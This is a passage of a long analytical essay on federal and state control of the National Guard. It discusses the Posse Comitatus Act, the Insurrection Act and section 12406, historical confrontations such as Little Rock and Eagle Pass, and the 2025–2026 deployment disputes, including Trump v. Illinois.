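The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use federal troops "to execute the laws" (quoted in Reason, 2026) unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it. The act does not apply to Guard members on state active duty or under Title 32. PolicyRisk's summary of Guard law lists checkpoints, border patrols and quarantine enforcement as examples of work they can do for a governor. According to Protect Democracy, the act applies once the president federalizes them, unless the president has invoked an exception such as the Insurrection Act.

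A Guard unit under a cooperative governor can do more policing than the same unit under the president's direct command, so Title 32 is attractive to a president who has enough allies among the governors. A president without such allies has good reason to invoke the Insurrection Act, which provides both the soldiers and the authority to use them as police.

Federal troops may be able to protect federal staff and property even when no exception to the act applies. California conceded in 2025 that using them this way would not violate the act. Presidents have claimed a "protective power" to do so without any statute. If courts let "protection" include following immigration agents on raids, it becomes hard to separate guarding officers from enforcing the law. Executive Functions' *President Trump Holds the Legal Cards on the Use of the Military* treats this power and the Insurrection Act as much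 stronger tools than section 12406. Mirasola disputes that the Constitution gives presidents such power in peacetime.

The Posse Comitatus Act is also a safeguard that depends on cooperation, because federal prosecutors bring the charges. In the opening case, where every prosecutor obeys the president, a soldier who breaks the act faces little risk of prosecution until the next administration, and a pardon could remove that later risk too.

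### The day a unit changes hands

Federalization alters nearly everything about a unit except the people in it.

| | Under the governor | After federalization |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Governor, through the adjutant general | President, through the defense secretary and federal commanders |
| Pay | The state in state active duty; the national government under Title 32 | National government |
| Discipline | State military law | Federal military law |
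| Policing | Allowed within state law | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| Equipment | Available to the governor | Goes with the unit |
| Place | Home state, or a place that accepts the troops | Inside or outside the United States, as the president decides |
| End date | Governor decides | President decides, within each member's term of enlistment |

Federal military law applies to Guard members from the moment the call requires them to respond, even if they have not reported. A sergeant who stays home because the governor asked the Guard to refuse the call can therefore be court-martialed, much as Jacob Mott was. The governor's request has no legal force, because a member whom the president orders to active duty is relieved of duty in the state's Guard from the same date.

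A Guard sergeant has to decide on the first night whether to obey the call-up, even though a court might later rule it unlawful. In the Los Angeles dispute, a district judge ruled against the president within five days, and the Ninth Circuit suspended that ruling a week later. Somin (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* that sixteen months passed before the same appeals court held that the call-up was probably illegal. The deployment had ended long before that ruling.

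A president can also federalize a state's Guard just to keep the governor from using it. In September 1963, during a conflict over the integration of Tuskegee High School, President Kennedy called the whole Alabama Guard to active duty and kept it on standby in its armories for four days. The National Guard's own list of federalizations, *Federalization of Guard up to 2025*, records the order. The soldiers only had to obey the call-up to become unavailable to Governor George Wallace. Federalization is therefore useful even to a president who doubts that the troops would carry out a harsher order.

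The handover still passes through a state official. California's adjutant general is subordinate only to the governor, who could order that officer not to cooperate. If the president's call were valid, the governor's order would be void, and the president could go directly to the unit's commanders. Such a refusal might delay the handover by a few hours and would alert everyone else, but Guard members who refused would risk their careers and liberty on a guess about how the courts will rule.

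### Money, equipment and recognition

Washington can also put pressure on a Guard it has not federalized. In *Perpich* the Supreme Court observed that the national government provides "virtually all of the funding", along with most of the equipment and leadership. A governor can keep soldiers on state active duty without federal help, but the state must then pay for their wages, fuel and food. It can afford to do so for a week, but perhaps not for a year.

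Equipment that the national government issues to the Guard remains federal property under *Title 32* of the U.S. Code, and a property and fiscal officer in each state accounts for it to the federal government. If the Army demanded its helicopters back during a dispute, the governor could refuse and keep using them, at least until spare parts ran out, but would be withholding federal property and would lose the advantage of being clearly in the right.

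A president can also use federal recognition to influence the Guard less visibly. An officer appointed by a state still needs this recognition to hold a place in the national government's reserve and draw federal pay. The government can withdraw it from officers whom a review board finds unfit and from units that fall short of federal standards. A president could misuse such reviews to remove commanders who seem too loyal to their governor, though the process would take time and leave written records.

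States have a little protection against a president who wants to change their Guard units or withhold support from them. The president decides which kinds of units each state maintains, but needs the governor's approval to change a unit located entirely within one state. Withholding money or aircraft from a state unit also hurts the president, because the unit is then no use in a foreign war either.

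### What the state has left

A state that loses its whole Guard keeps its police, its civilian agencies and its state defense force. The defense force became constitutionally important in *Perpich*, where Minnesota argued that federal control of the Guard left it without the militia the Constitution promised. The Court saw no basis for this complaint as long as the state was permitted to maintain a separate force, at its own expense, that was exempt from the federal draft.

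The exemption may not stop a president from calling up a state defense force under the Insurrection Act. It prevents the national government from drafting these forces into the "armed forces", but the act lets the president call the "militia", which it treats as separate. A footnote in *Perpich* raised this possibility and left the question open. No court has yet confirmed that state defense forces are exempt in the emergencies the act covers, though governors usually regard them as the only soldiers a president cannot take.

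For now the forces are too small for a president to bother with, at roughly 3 percent of the Guard's authorized strength. A governor who wanted a useful replacement for the Guard would have to buy weapons and vehicles, pay for training and recruit thousands of people who are not already in the Guard or reserves. That would take years, and Congress could again withdraw its permission before then.

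### Who decides whether there is an emergency?

Governors usually cannot veto the president's decision, so the main legal protection against a false claim of emergency is review by a judge. The case for leaving the decision to the president starts with *Martin v. Mott*, in which Justice Story worried that an army could not function if every soldier judged for himself whether there was an emergency. An emergency may also be over before a court has heard the evidence. The Ninth Circuit added that Congress kept much of the 1795 law's wording in section 12406 despite knowing how the Supreme Court had read it.

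The Center for Immigration Studies' *Don't Fear the Insurrection Act* defends reading the act as making the president "the sole and exclusive judge" of the facts. The center, which favors lower immigration, also notes that critics of the act have called it a "blank check". The point is fair, because reformers who tell Congress the act is limitless make it harder to persuade a judge that it has limits.

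Political criticism also provides some restraint. NDU Press (2020), the National Defense University's publisher, reported that presidents had gone 28 years without using the act, the longest gap in American history, partly because critics attack such deployments as federal overreach. But criticism won't restrain a president who no longer fears it, and that is the kind of president the check has to stop.

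Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, makes the most detailed argument for closer review in *Deference Due?* (2026), based on the word "considers". The judicial-proceedings trigger applies when the president *considers* that enforcement has become impracticable, so courts owe deference there. The other three triggers apply when something *is* the case, such as an insurrection against a state. In those provisions, the president "considers" only which measures are necessary, not whether the trigger exists.

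The drafting history supports the same reading. Braver finds that Congress rejected deferential language in 1792. In 1861, Congress added an equivalent of "considers" to the judicial-proceedings trigger alone, to settle a controversy over Lincoln's use of force against the seceding states. It left such wording out of both triggers it created in 1871.

The distinction is persuasive as a reading of the text, but it gives states limited protection because a president who expects to lose under the other triggers can invoke the judicial-proceedings trigger and receive the deference. Braver accepts this but argues that courts can still enforce limits in the provision. One possible limit is its wording, which would require a president to explain why ordinary court proceedings cannot deal with a protest when judges are sitting and marshals are making arrests.

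The older cases also support the president less clearly than they seem to. Croner points out that Mott was a subordinate resisting a call during a foreign invasion, so his case offers little guidance on how courts review a president's response to domestic unrest. The Ninth Circuit used *Luther v. Borden* (1849) to extend *Mott* to domestic disputes, but the president never called out the militia in *Luther*. The federal appeals court in Chicago took a more useful approach in 2025, deferring to the president on the facts but deciding for itself what the statute's words mean. If the government reports that protesters shouted at election officials, for example, a judge might accept the report and still rule that shouting is not rebellion.

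Even specialists are unsure how much deference presidents still get. Somin reads the Ninth Circuit's October 2026 decision as allowing only limited deference. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History*, welcomes the result but objects that the court still called its review "highly deferential". The president lost anyway, so even a deferential standard can constrain a president. The Supreme Court has not decided how much deference a president gets under the Insurrection Act.

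Even a court that reviews the facts strictly will find obstruction, one of the Insurrection Act's triggers, in many ordinary protests. Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, argue from the drafting history that the act limits presidents substantially. If courts agree, a chained office door would no longer be enough to invoke the act, but otherwise only Congress can narrow the trigger.

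### Proposals for reform

Calls for a new statute have come from several sources. The American Law Institute, whose lawyers hold a range of political views, warned in 2024 about "vague triggers for the indefinite domestic use of military force", Reason reports. Goitein and Nunn (2023), in *Reforming the Insurrection Act to Guard Against Abuse*, argue that the act belongs to a time when the federal government had hardly any civilian officers to send against the Klan. The government now has well over 100,000 such officers.

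Their proposal, which the Brennan Center summarizes, would define the triggers more clearly, specify what troops may do, authorize judicial review and require Congress to approve any deployment longer than seven days. Braver (2026), in *Eliminating the Insurrection Act's Broadest Triggers and Deference*, wants Congress to go further by abolishing the obstruction trigger, ending judicial deference and limiting the protective power. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, would replace the current laws with a single modern statute that has enforceable limits and court review. This would help because a president who is blocked under one law today can try another.

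The seven-day limit may be the most useful of these ideas against a president who ignores judges, because people can agree that seven days have passed even if they disagree about whether a riot is an insurrection. If Congress has not voted by the eighth day, every governor, adjutant general and Guard member knows that the president's authority has expired, and knows that the others know it too. De Figueiredo and Weingast thought this kind of clear line could help states resist together. The limit would not return the Guard to its governors by itself, since federal commanders would still have to release the units. But a soldier who went home on the eighth day would have a much better legal defense than Jacob Mott had.

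A governor's veto would protect the states more directly, but it would also have let southern governors block the troops Congress wanted to send against the Klan and the troops who enforced school desegregation at Little Rock in 1957.

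## Have American states used their forces for liberty or against it?

Southern governors raised armed men against the federal government long before Little Rock. In November 1832 a South Carolina convention declared two federal tariffs void inside the state from the following February, a step known as nullification. The tariffs protected northern manufacturers and made imports more expensive for southern planters. Governor Robert Hayne called for men to resist collection of the tariffs, and about 25,000 volunteered.

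President Andrew Jackson called armed disunion treason, reinforced the forts in Charleston harbor and asked Congress for more power. The Force Bill of 1833 authorized him to use the army and navy to collect the tariff, according to the history site Brewminate. The bill also let customs officers work from a fort or a ship, where the state could not easily reach them. No other state joined South Carolina, and several southern legislatures condemned it. Jackson signed the Force Bill on the same day as a compromise that lowered the tariff over nine years, and South Carolina then withdrew its nullification. The federal government kept the power to tax, though the planters got much of what they wanted.

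In the 1850s northern states defied the federal government for a better cause. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 let slaveholders claim people before federal commissioners, without a jury, and the person claimed could not testify. Wisconsin's supreme court declared the act unconstitutional, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1859. Several states passed "personal liberty laws", which closed state jails to captured fugitives or gave them lawyers.

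The northern militias did much less for enslaved people. In 1854 federal officers in Boston seized Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery in Virginia. President Franklin Pierce sent marines and soldiers to get him onto a ship. The mayor called out militia companies, which in effect helped return Burns to slavery by holding back the crowds while the escort marched him to the harbor. The next year the Massachusetts legislature barred the militia from taking any part in returning fugitives, with fines and prison for violators. Federal officers never returned another fugitive from the state, probably in part because returning Burns had been so costly and unpopular.

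National forces supported slavery in these disputes. *The United States Military, State Development, and Slavery in the Early Republic* (2017) lists returning fugitives and deterring slave revolts among the military's activities before 1861.

The Civil War began in early 1861 with troops from the seceding states seizing federal forts and arsenals across the South. Texas volunteers surrounded the Army's headquarters in San Antonio until its commander surrendered every federal post in the state. The regular Army had only about 16,000 soldiers, most on the western frontier. After the attack on Fort Sumter in April, President Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen. Six governors of slave states refused, and four of those states then joined the Confederacy. Northern governors offered more men than Lincoln had asked for.

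Madison was right that state forces could far outnumber a national army, but he had pictured the states united against the national government. In 1861 most of them sided with it, and Lincoln defeated the seceding states with regiments that the others had raised. More than 600,000 soldiers died, and the war ended slavery, which the Confederacy had taken up arms to protect.

### Little Rock, 1957

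In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Every southern state except North Carolina and Texas answered with resolutions of "interposition", the claim that a state may place its own sovereignty between its citizens and an unlawful federal act. Paul Scheips describes this campaign in *The Role of Federal Military Forces, 1945–1992*, the Army's official history.

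President Eisenhower was reluctant to enforce desegregation. In 1956 he let the University of Alabama expel its first Black student, Autherine Lucy. The same year, the governor of Texas sent state Rangers to Mansfield, where a crowd was defying a court order by keeping Black students out of the high school. The Rangers left the students outside, the federal government did not intervene, and the school stayed segregated until 1965. Eisenhower said he could not imagine ever sending troops to enforce a federal court's orders.

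Some governors used their soldiers to protect liberty. When a mob drove Black students out of the high school in Clinton, Tennessee, Governor Frank Clement called out the National Guard. The Guard restored order, and the students returned for a time.

Arkansas's governor, Orval Faubus, followed the Texan approach but used more soldiers. On September 2, 1957, the day before Central High School in Little Rock was due to admit its first Black students under a court order, he called up part of the Arkansas Guard, saying he expected riots. By morning 270 guardsmen ringed the school. Their rifles were unloaded, but they had ammunition at hand. That evening Faubus ordered the guardsmen to keep Black students out of white schools. The next day they turned away fifteen-year-old Elizabeth Eckford, who had walked a block through a shouting crowd to reach them.

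The FBI looked for evidence of the violence Faubus had predicted, and a senior Justice Department official concluded from its inquiry that the call-up was "a hoax perpetrated for political reasons". Eisenhower met Faubus on September 14 and asked him to change the Guard's orders. Faubus seemed to agree but went home and did nothing. On September 20 a federal judge, Ronald Davies, ordered him and his commanders to stop obstructing the court, and Faubus withdrew the Guard. On September 23 city police slipped the Black students into the school past a crowd that grew to about 1,000. Officials sent them home soon after noon because they feared the mob would attack.

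The next day, Eisenhower used the Insurrection Act to take control of the whole Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 men, from Faubus and to send some 1,000 paratroopers of the 101st Airborne Division from Kentucky. The airlift was complete less than ten hours after the first alert. On September 25, paratroopers with fixed bayonets surrounded the school, and 22 soldiers walked the nine Black students through the front door.

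The Army had not been sure that the Arkansas Guard would obey. In mid-September it surveyed opinion among the members and estimated how many would answer a federal call:

| What the president might ask of them | Share expected to report |
|---|---|
| Duty unrelated to the court order | 80% |
| Enforcing the court order | 75% |
| Opposing other state forces, such as the police | 65% |

This doubt was a main reason for sending paratroopers. Faubus refused to pass on the call-up, and his adjutant general hesitated before doing so. But the Army historian Robert Coakley, whom Scheips quotes, found that no guardsman with a legal duty to report stayed away because he opposed the mission. Other Arkansas soldiers had kept the students out of school, but within weeks guardsmen were escorting them.

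The guardsmen protected the Black students less well than the paratroopers had. When guardsmen took over inside the school on October 1, a group of white students shoved, kicked and tripped the Black students, and the guardsmen mostly left discipline to overstretched teachers. The Army put paratroopers back in the corridors two days later. Many guardsmen privately sympathized with the segregationists. They obeyed their orders, but the students' safety also depended on how energetically they did so.

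The last paratroopers on guard duty left on November 27, and the Guard stayed until May 29, 1958. The operation cost about $5.3 million. One of the nine, Ernest Green, graduated that spring. Faubus won his party's primary by a landslide in July, then closed all of Little Rock's senior high schools from September 1958 until August 1959. Eisenhower had foreseen this and told Republican leaders that soldiers could not stop a state from closing its schools to everyone. The closure required no soldiers and lasted much longer than the Guard's exclusion of the Black students, which had ended in less than three weeks.

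### Mississippi and Alabama, 1962 and 1963

In 1962 a federal court ordered the University of Mississippi, in Oxford, to admit James Meredith, a Black veteran. Governor Ross Barnett publicly refused but negotiated privately with Attorney General Robert Kennedy. Barnett once suggested that federal soldiers draw their weapons so that he could be seen yielding to force. The two men settled on a quieter plan in which Meredith would arrive on Sunday, September 30, and the state police would help keep order.

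The police left their roadblocks that evening as a crowd gathered around some 300 federal marshals. The police returned after Robert Kennedy complained to Barnett, then left again in a convoy of 43 cars. Rioters attacked the marshals with bricks, pipes and eventually guns. Two people died, and the Justice Department counted 166 injuries among its officers. Barnett's police had not fired at anyone, and Justice Department officials later considered it a gain that the police had not joined the mob. Still, a state can expose people to serious violence by withdrawing its police, even if it uses no violence itself.

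President John F. Kennedy had federalized the Mississippi Guard early that morning. More than 92 percent of its nearly 11,000 members reported, and the state's adjutant general said that nobody had willfully refused. The first soldiers to reach the marshals came from the Guard armory in Oxford. By October 2 the Army had about 12,000 troops in the area, three-quarters of them regulars, and had alerted or deployed more than 30,000 in total. Meredith registered on Monday morning.

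Edwin Walker, a retired general who had called for 10,000 volunteers to come to Mississippi, was among those arrested in Oxford. Five years earlier he had commanded the federal troops at Little Rock. A newspaper editor who had lunch with him there recalled him complaining that he was duty-bound to help Communists fight segregation. Walker had carried out his orders anyway, under close supervision from Washington.

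Alabama's governor, George Wallace, promised to personally bar Black students from the state university. By June 10, 1963, he had about 1,300 guardsmen and state police in Tuscaloosa. The next morning he stood in a doorway and refused to let Vivian Malone and James Hood register. President Kennedy federalized all 17,000 members of the Alabama Guard, including the soldiers Wallace had sent to the town. That afternoon a Guard general saluted Wallace and said it was his sad duty to ask the governor to step aside. Wallace made a short speech and left.

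### Eagle Pass, 2024

On the night of January 10, 2024, Texas guardsmen and state troopers took over Shelby Park, a 47-acre city park on the Rio Grande in Eagle Pass. They then kept Border Patrol agents away from a 2.5-mile stretch of the river, according to a federal court filing reported by The Texas Tribune (2024). The Migration Policy Institute's *Standoff at Eagle Pass* says this was apparently the first time a state had used its Guard against federal authorities since Faubus. Governor Greg Abbott argued that the Constitution let Texas defend itself because the number of migrants amounted to an invasion. Three federal appeals courts had rejected similar arguments in the 1990s.

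Two days later Mexican officials told the Border Patrol that two migrants were in trouble in the river and that three others, two of them children, had already drowned. Guardsmen at the gate refused to let agents in to attempt a rescue. Mexican officials rescued the two survivors. Texas later said it would admit agents in emergencies.

Washington neither federalized the Texas Guard nor sued over the park. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that month that federal agents could cut the razor wire Texas had laid, but it did not order Texas to give them access to it. Unlike Faubus, Texas was therefore not clearly defying a court. Twenty-five Republican governors signed a statement supporting Texas, and Florida sent guardsmen to patrol the park. President Biden was also facing an election in which the border was one of his party's weakest issues, and a fight over the park would have drawn more attention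 to it.

The state withdrew its guardsmen from the gates in April 2025, after Donald Trump had become president. Abbott's office credited Trump's immigration policies, Spectrum News 13 (2025) reported. The mayor of Eagle Pass, which owns the park, had not agreed to the seizure and said the reopening happened without his knowledge.

### Does Washington win once it sends troops?

| Confrontation | What state forces did | Federal troops | Who got their way |
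|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, 1832–33 | Volunteers prepared to resist tariff collection | Reinforced Charleston but did not fight | Washington in law; South Carolina partly in policy |
| Massachusetts, 1854 | Militia controlled the crowds during Burns's return | Escorted Burns to the ship | Washington |
| Eleven southern states, 1861–65 | Seized forts and fought a war | Fought alongside northern regiments | Washington |
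| Mansfield, Texas, 1956 | Rangers left Black students outside | None | Texas, until 1965 |
| Arkansas, 1957 | Guard kept Black students out | About 1,000 paratroopers, plus the federalized Guard | Washington, though the schools later closed for a year |
| Mississippi, 1962 | Police abandoned the marshals | About 12,000 near Oxford | Washington |
| Alabama, 1963 | Guard and police massed in Tuscaloosa | Federalized Guard | Washington |
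| Texas, 2024–25 | Guard shut out the Border Patrol | None | Texas |

The federal government got most or all of what it wanted each time it committed troops, and the two clear state victories came when it sent none. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and they aren't a fair sample. A governor who expects to lose may back down before any troops move, and a president who expects a bitter fight may decide, as Biden apparently did, that winning isn't worth it. State forces could therefore have deterred the federal government in cases that no historian would list as confrontations.

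The pattern is still discouraging for the opening case, in which the president is willing to use force and every federal soldier obeys. The president's reluctance to use force saved Texas in 2024. The Guard's behavior is also discouraging, since Mississippi and Alabama guardsmen served the president within hours of his taking them from their governors, even though many of their neighbors hated the cause.

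But those presidents were enforcing court orders. A guardsman in 1962 who disliked his mission could correctly tell himself that the law required it. If a judge had ruled that a president was breaking the law, a soldier might find it easier to refuse, but these cases don't show how much easier. The Arkansas survey provides weak evidence, because expected turnout fell by only 15 points between ordinary duty and the most unwelcome task the Army asked about.

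Cooperation among states may also matter. South Carolina acted alone in 1832 and had to compromise. In 1957 a committee of southern governors tried to mediate between Faubus and Eisenhower, but no other state sent soldiers to Little Rock. Half the country's governors backed Texas against Biden. This fits the theory that resistance works better when states expect others to join, though Biden's political troubles would explain the result in Texas about as well.

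### What the states were protecting

The states' causes in these confrontations were slavery, segregation, cheaper imports, the freedom of fugitives and a stricter border. Separate command lets a state's leaders protect whatever they want to, and for much of American history they protected white rule.

State soldiers have a worse record on liberty than state governments generally. The northern states resisted the Fugitive Slave Act mainly through laws, courts and refusing the use of their jails, and the most useful order Massachusetts gave its militia was not to help enforce the Act. In Clinton the Guard protected Black students, but it was helping to carry out a federal court's order. In none of the confrontations in the table did a governor's soldiers defend people's liberty against a president who was breaking the law. But no president in these confrontations tried to seize power nationally,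 so they don't test whether state forces can check one who does.

In *Boundary Control* (2012), the political scientist Edward Gibson studies how undemocratic local governments survive inside a democratic country, comparing the American South after Reconstruction with provinces in Argentina and Mexico. He argues that a local ruler stays in power by keeping conflict local, where the ruler is strongest, while opponents try to bring in allies from outside. The ruler therefore tries to control the links between the province and the capital, and to gain enough influence in national politics that the national government does not intervene.

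For about seventy years, southern politicians used poll taxes, literacy tests and party primaries open only to white voters to shut Black citizens out of elections. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. Black residents who could not vote still counted toward the South's seats in the House, and southern senators blocked federal bills against lynching. This fits well with Wechsler's theory that representation in Congress protects the states, but here it protected state governments that most Black residents had no say in choosing.

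Robert Mickey, in *Paths Out of Dixie* (2015), treats the eleven states of the former Confederacy as authoritarian enclaves and follows three of them, Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina, from 1944 to 1972. National courts, parties and laws put pressure on all three, but each state gave way differently, depending on how united its rulers were and how firmly they controlled its institutions. South Carolina's leaders firmly controlled the police and used them to keep order when Clemson College admitted its first Black student in January 1963, four months after the riot at Oxford, Mississippi. This control helped them manage their retreat and keep federal troops away.

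### Grumbach's index

State governments can weaken democracy without using soldiers. In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (2022), Jacob Grumbach built a State Democracy Index from 51 indicators of electoral democracy for 2000 to 2018. He used it to test several explanations for why some states became less democratic, including close party competition, polarization, demographic change and the interests of groups in the national party coalitions.

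The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in scores in states that came under a party's control with the change over the same years in states that did not. This removes the effect of lasting differences between states such as Vermont and Alabama. Grumbach's *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* reports in its abstract that, of the factors tested, only Republican control of state government has a large effect, and that it "dramatically reduces" a state's democratic performance.

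The comparison assumes that the two groups of states would have followed similar paths if party control had not changed, which is hard to verify. Any such index also depends on judgments about which election laws are undemocratic, and many Republicans would dispute some of those judgments. The result applies only to the period studied, since Democrats ran the one-party South that Gibson and Mickey describe. Grumbach's updated index, *State Democracy Index 2.0*, covers all fifty states from 2000 to 2023. *Economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (2025) uses the new data and describes the index as measuring electoral integrity, suffrage and gerrymandering (drawing districts to favor one party).

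Grumbach suggests that the incentives of groups in national party coalitions may determine the health of democracy in the states. If that is right, the state governments most willing to tilt their own elections might also be the most willing to help a president of their party tilt national ones.

### Is the check worth having anyway?

Defenders of federalism can answer that a safeguard may be valuable even if some of its users are unjust. Few people would abolish jury trials because guilty defendants use them, or the free press because liars do. Just Security points out that states defended segregation but also opposed the Fugitive Slave Act. If the country had had a single national government in 1850, it would probably have used every jailer and constable in Boston to return fugitives.

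Protect Democracy's *How did we get here* says there is merit in Madison's "double security", the idea that two levels of government will control each other, but warns that states can be the threat themselves. Whether the defenders are right depends on how likely a lawless president is, how much the states would reduce that president's chance of success, and how much harm states do with the same independence in the meantime. Seventy years of Jim Crow was a very large harm, and a lawless president may never come to power.

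Separate armed forces account for only part of that harm, however. Segregation survived mostly because Congress, the courts and a succession of presidents tolerated it. When Eisenhower and Kennedy finally acted, the state Guards delayed them by days or weeks. Abolishing the Guards in 1900 would probably not have ended Jim Crow much sooner. This helps defenders of separate forces answer the charge that such forces do harm, but it weakens their claim that the forces can check a president, because a force that could barely delay Eisenhower may not delay a lawless president for long either.

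The defenders' argument also depends on state forces being a stronger check on unlawful orders than they were on lawful ones. A president can federalize the Guard just as easily in either case, so any difference has to come from a judge who rules against the president, guardsmen who believe the judge, and other governors who refuse to lend their troops. If these people respond to the law, the states can restrain a lawless president and still give way to a lawful one. If they respond only to party or to whoever pays them, state forces will protect an unjust governor about as well as a just one.

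## What did the National Guard disputes of 2025 and 2026 show?

The disputes that began in Los Angeles in June 2025 are the best recent evidence of how governors, guardsmen and judges respond when a president takes command of a state's soldiers against its wishes. Before then, no president had deployed a state's Guard without its governor's permission since 1965, according to PBS's *Trump allowed to keep control of National Guard troops*. President Trump did so in three states within about four months.

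### Where the troops went

Immigration raids set off protests in Los Angeles in early June, and some protesters attacked federal officers. The president put 2,000 members of the California Guard under federal command on June 7 and another 2,000 on June 9 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He relied only on section 12406 (Ninth Circuit, 2025) and ordered the troops to protect federal staff and property for 60 days. He also sent 700 Marines, who are never under a governor's command.

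District Judge Charles Breyer ruled for California on June 12, but the troops stayed because the Ninth Circuit suspended the ruling. The administration sent most of them home over the summer and kept about 300 through new orders in August and October. In September, after a trial, Breyer ruled that the deployment had also broken the Posse Comitatus Act. On December 10 he ordered the administration to return the remaining guardsmen to state control. Los Angeles had long been calm by then, and local police could manage any protests, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025). The troops left the city five days after the order, more than six months after the first arrived.

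In late September the president called up 200 members of the Oregon Guard to protect a building in Portland used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). District Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, blocked the order within a week. The administration responded by sending some of its California guardsmen to Oregon, and Immergut blocked that too. On October 20 a panel of the Ninth Circuit (2025) sided with the president, but a larger group of the court's judges took over the case. Immergut permanently barred the deployment on November 7. She found that the protests had been violent in June but civilian police had quickly brought them under control.

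In early October the president sent 300 guardsmen to the Chicago area, along with soldiers from Texas. On October 9 District Judge April Perry barred their deployment anywhere in Illinois. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, let the president keep command of the soldiers but did not let him deploy them.

The other deployments did not require the president to take control of a governor's troops. In August he sent about 2,000 guardsmen into Washington. Roughly 800 came from the District's own Guard, which he always commands, and Republican-led states lent the rest. After a gunman shot two members of the West Virginia Guard there in November, killing one, the president ordered in 500 more. Tennessee's governor agreed to a federal request for troops in Memphis, who arrived in October, and Louisiana's governor welcomed troops to New Orleans at the end of December. The Congressional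 Budget Office estimated that the first five deployments had cost $496 million by the end of 2025.

| Place and start | Forces | Legal basis for the Guard | Governor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, June 2025 | 4,000 California guardsmen and 700 Marines | Section 12406 | Democrat, objected | Guard left the city in December 2025 |
| Washington, August 2025 | About 2,000 guardsmen at first | President's command of the District's Guard; Title 32 for the others | None | President extended it to the end of 2026 |
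| Portland, September 2025 | 200 Oregon guardsmen, then some Californians | Section 12406 | Democrat, objected | Judge blocked it; troops withdrew by January 2026 |
| Memphis, October 2025 | Tennessee guardsmen | Title 32 | Republican, agreed | Continued into 2026 |
| Chicago, October 2025 | 300 guardsmen and soldiers from Texas | Section 12406 | Democrat, objected | Judge blocked it; troops withdrew by January 2026 |
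| New Orleans, December 2025 | Louisiana guardsmen | Title 32 | Republican, agreed | Continued into 2026 |

The president gave up all three deployments that a governor opposed and continued the others into 2026. Opponents also sued over those, with less success. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025) reports that one judge found the Washington deployment probably unlawful and another ruled against the one in Memphis. But the troops stayed in both cities during the appeals.

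### *Trump v. Illinois*

The Chicago case reached the Supreme Court when the administration asked it to suspend Perry's order. Howe, in *Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to deploy National Guard in Illinois*, describes how the argument changed. Section 12406 lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. Both sides had assumed that "regular forces" meant civilian officers such as ICE agents, so they argued about whether protesters had stopped those officers from doing their jobs. Marty Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, filed a brief arguing that the phrase meant the full-time military. Perry had reached the same conclusion from the statute's history, and on October 29 the justices asked both sides to address that question.

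Lederman's reading makes a president consider the Army before calling on part-time local soldiers. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* explains why this order, which seems strange at first, made sense in 1908, when Congress passed the provision. People then considered the state militias badly led and undisciplined, and the regular Army more reliable and less partisan.

On December 23 the Court refused the administration's request by six votes to three. In an unsigned three-page order, five justices agreed that "regular forces" probably means the military. The administration had argued that if the law forbids a president to use the Army in Chicago, he is unable to execute the laws with it and may call the Guard. The five justices rejected this argument because the statute's test of whether the military can execute the laws probably applies only where the military may lawfully do so.

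The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids soldiers to execute the law, and the administration had not invoked any exception passed by Congress. It claimed instead that the president has an inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings, and that using soldiers for protection does not count as executing the law. The justices reasoned that section 12406 provides the Guard for executing the law, so if protection is not executing the law, the president cannot use the section to get troops for it.

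After Illinois's win, a president who relies on section 12406's ground of inability to execute the law can take a state's Guard from its governor only where he could also lawfully send regular soldiers. That will usually require the Insurrection Act, which already lets him call up the Guard directly. The inability ground therefore now adds little to a president's power over the Guard, but he can still use the Insurrection Act if he qualifies under it.

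Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the outcome on the narrower ground that the president had not yet determined that the *military* was unable to do the job. A ruling on that ground would have been much weaker, since a president could fix the problem by signing a new memorandum.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the majority had decided the case on an argument the state had not made in the lower courts. He also thought the president's inherent power was enough, and wrote that "the protection of federal officers from potentially lethal attacks should not be thwarted". Just Security answers that Congress, acting within its own powers, can limit a president's inherent powers, and that it has passed many laws on who protects federal property. Alito's procedural complaint is harder to dismiss, because the Court took up a large question with little briefing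 and no oral argument, as Kavanaugh also noted.

Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented and would have ruled for the president on the arguments the parties originally made, but he also asked when, if ever, the Constitution allows the government to use professional soldiers for law enforcement at home. A justice who doubts that such a power exists may not reliably side with a president who invokes the Insurrection Act.

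### What counts as a rebellion?

After *Trump v. Illinois*, the administration's best remaining argument in the Los Angeles case was that the protests were a rebellion or threatened to become one. Breyer had rejected this in June 2025, saying a rebellion had to be a "violent, armed, organized, open and avowed uprising against the government as a whole" (quoted in Davis Vanguard, *Federal Judge Orders Trump to Return California National Guard to State Control*, 2025). The protesters wanted to stop immigration raids, not overthrow the government. The Seventh Circuit took a similar view of Chicago in October, holding that sustained and occasionally violent protest against federal policy does not by itself create a danger of rebellion.

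A divided Ninth Circuit panel agreed on October 23, 2026. It upheld a preliminary injunction against the Los Angeles deployment and held that the deployment violated the separation of powers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. Presumably the court reasoned that the Constitution lets Congress decide when a president may call out the militia, so a president who does it without meeting Congress's conditions takes a power that belongs to Congress. Somin praises the court for defining rebellion narrowly.

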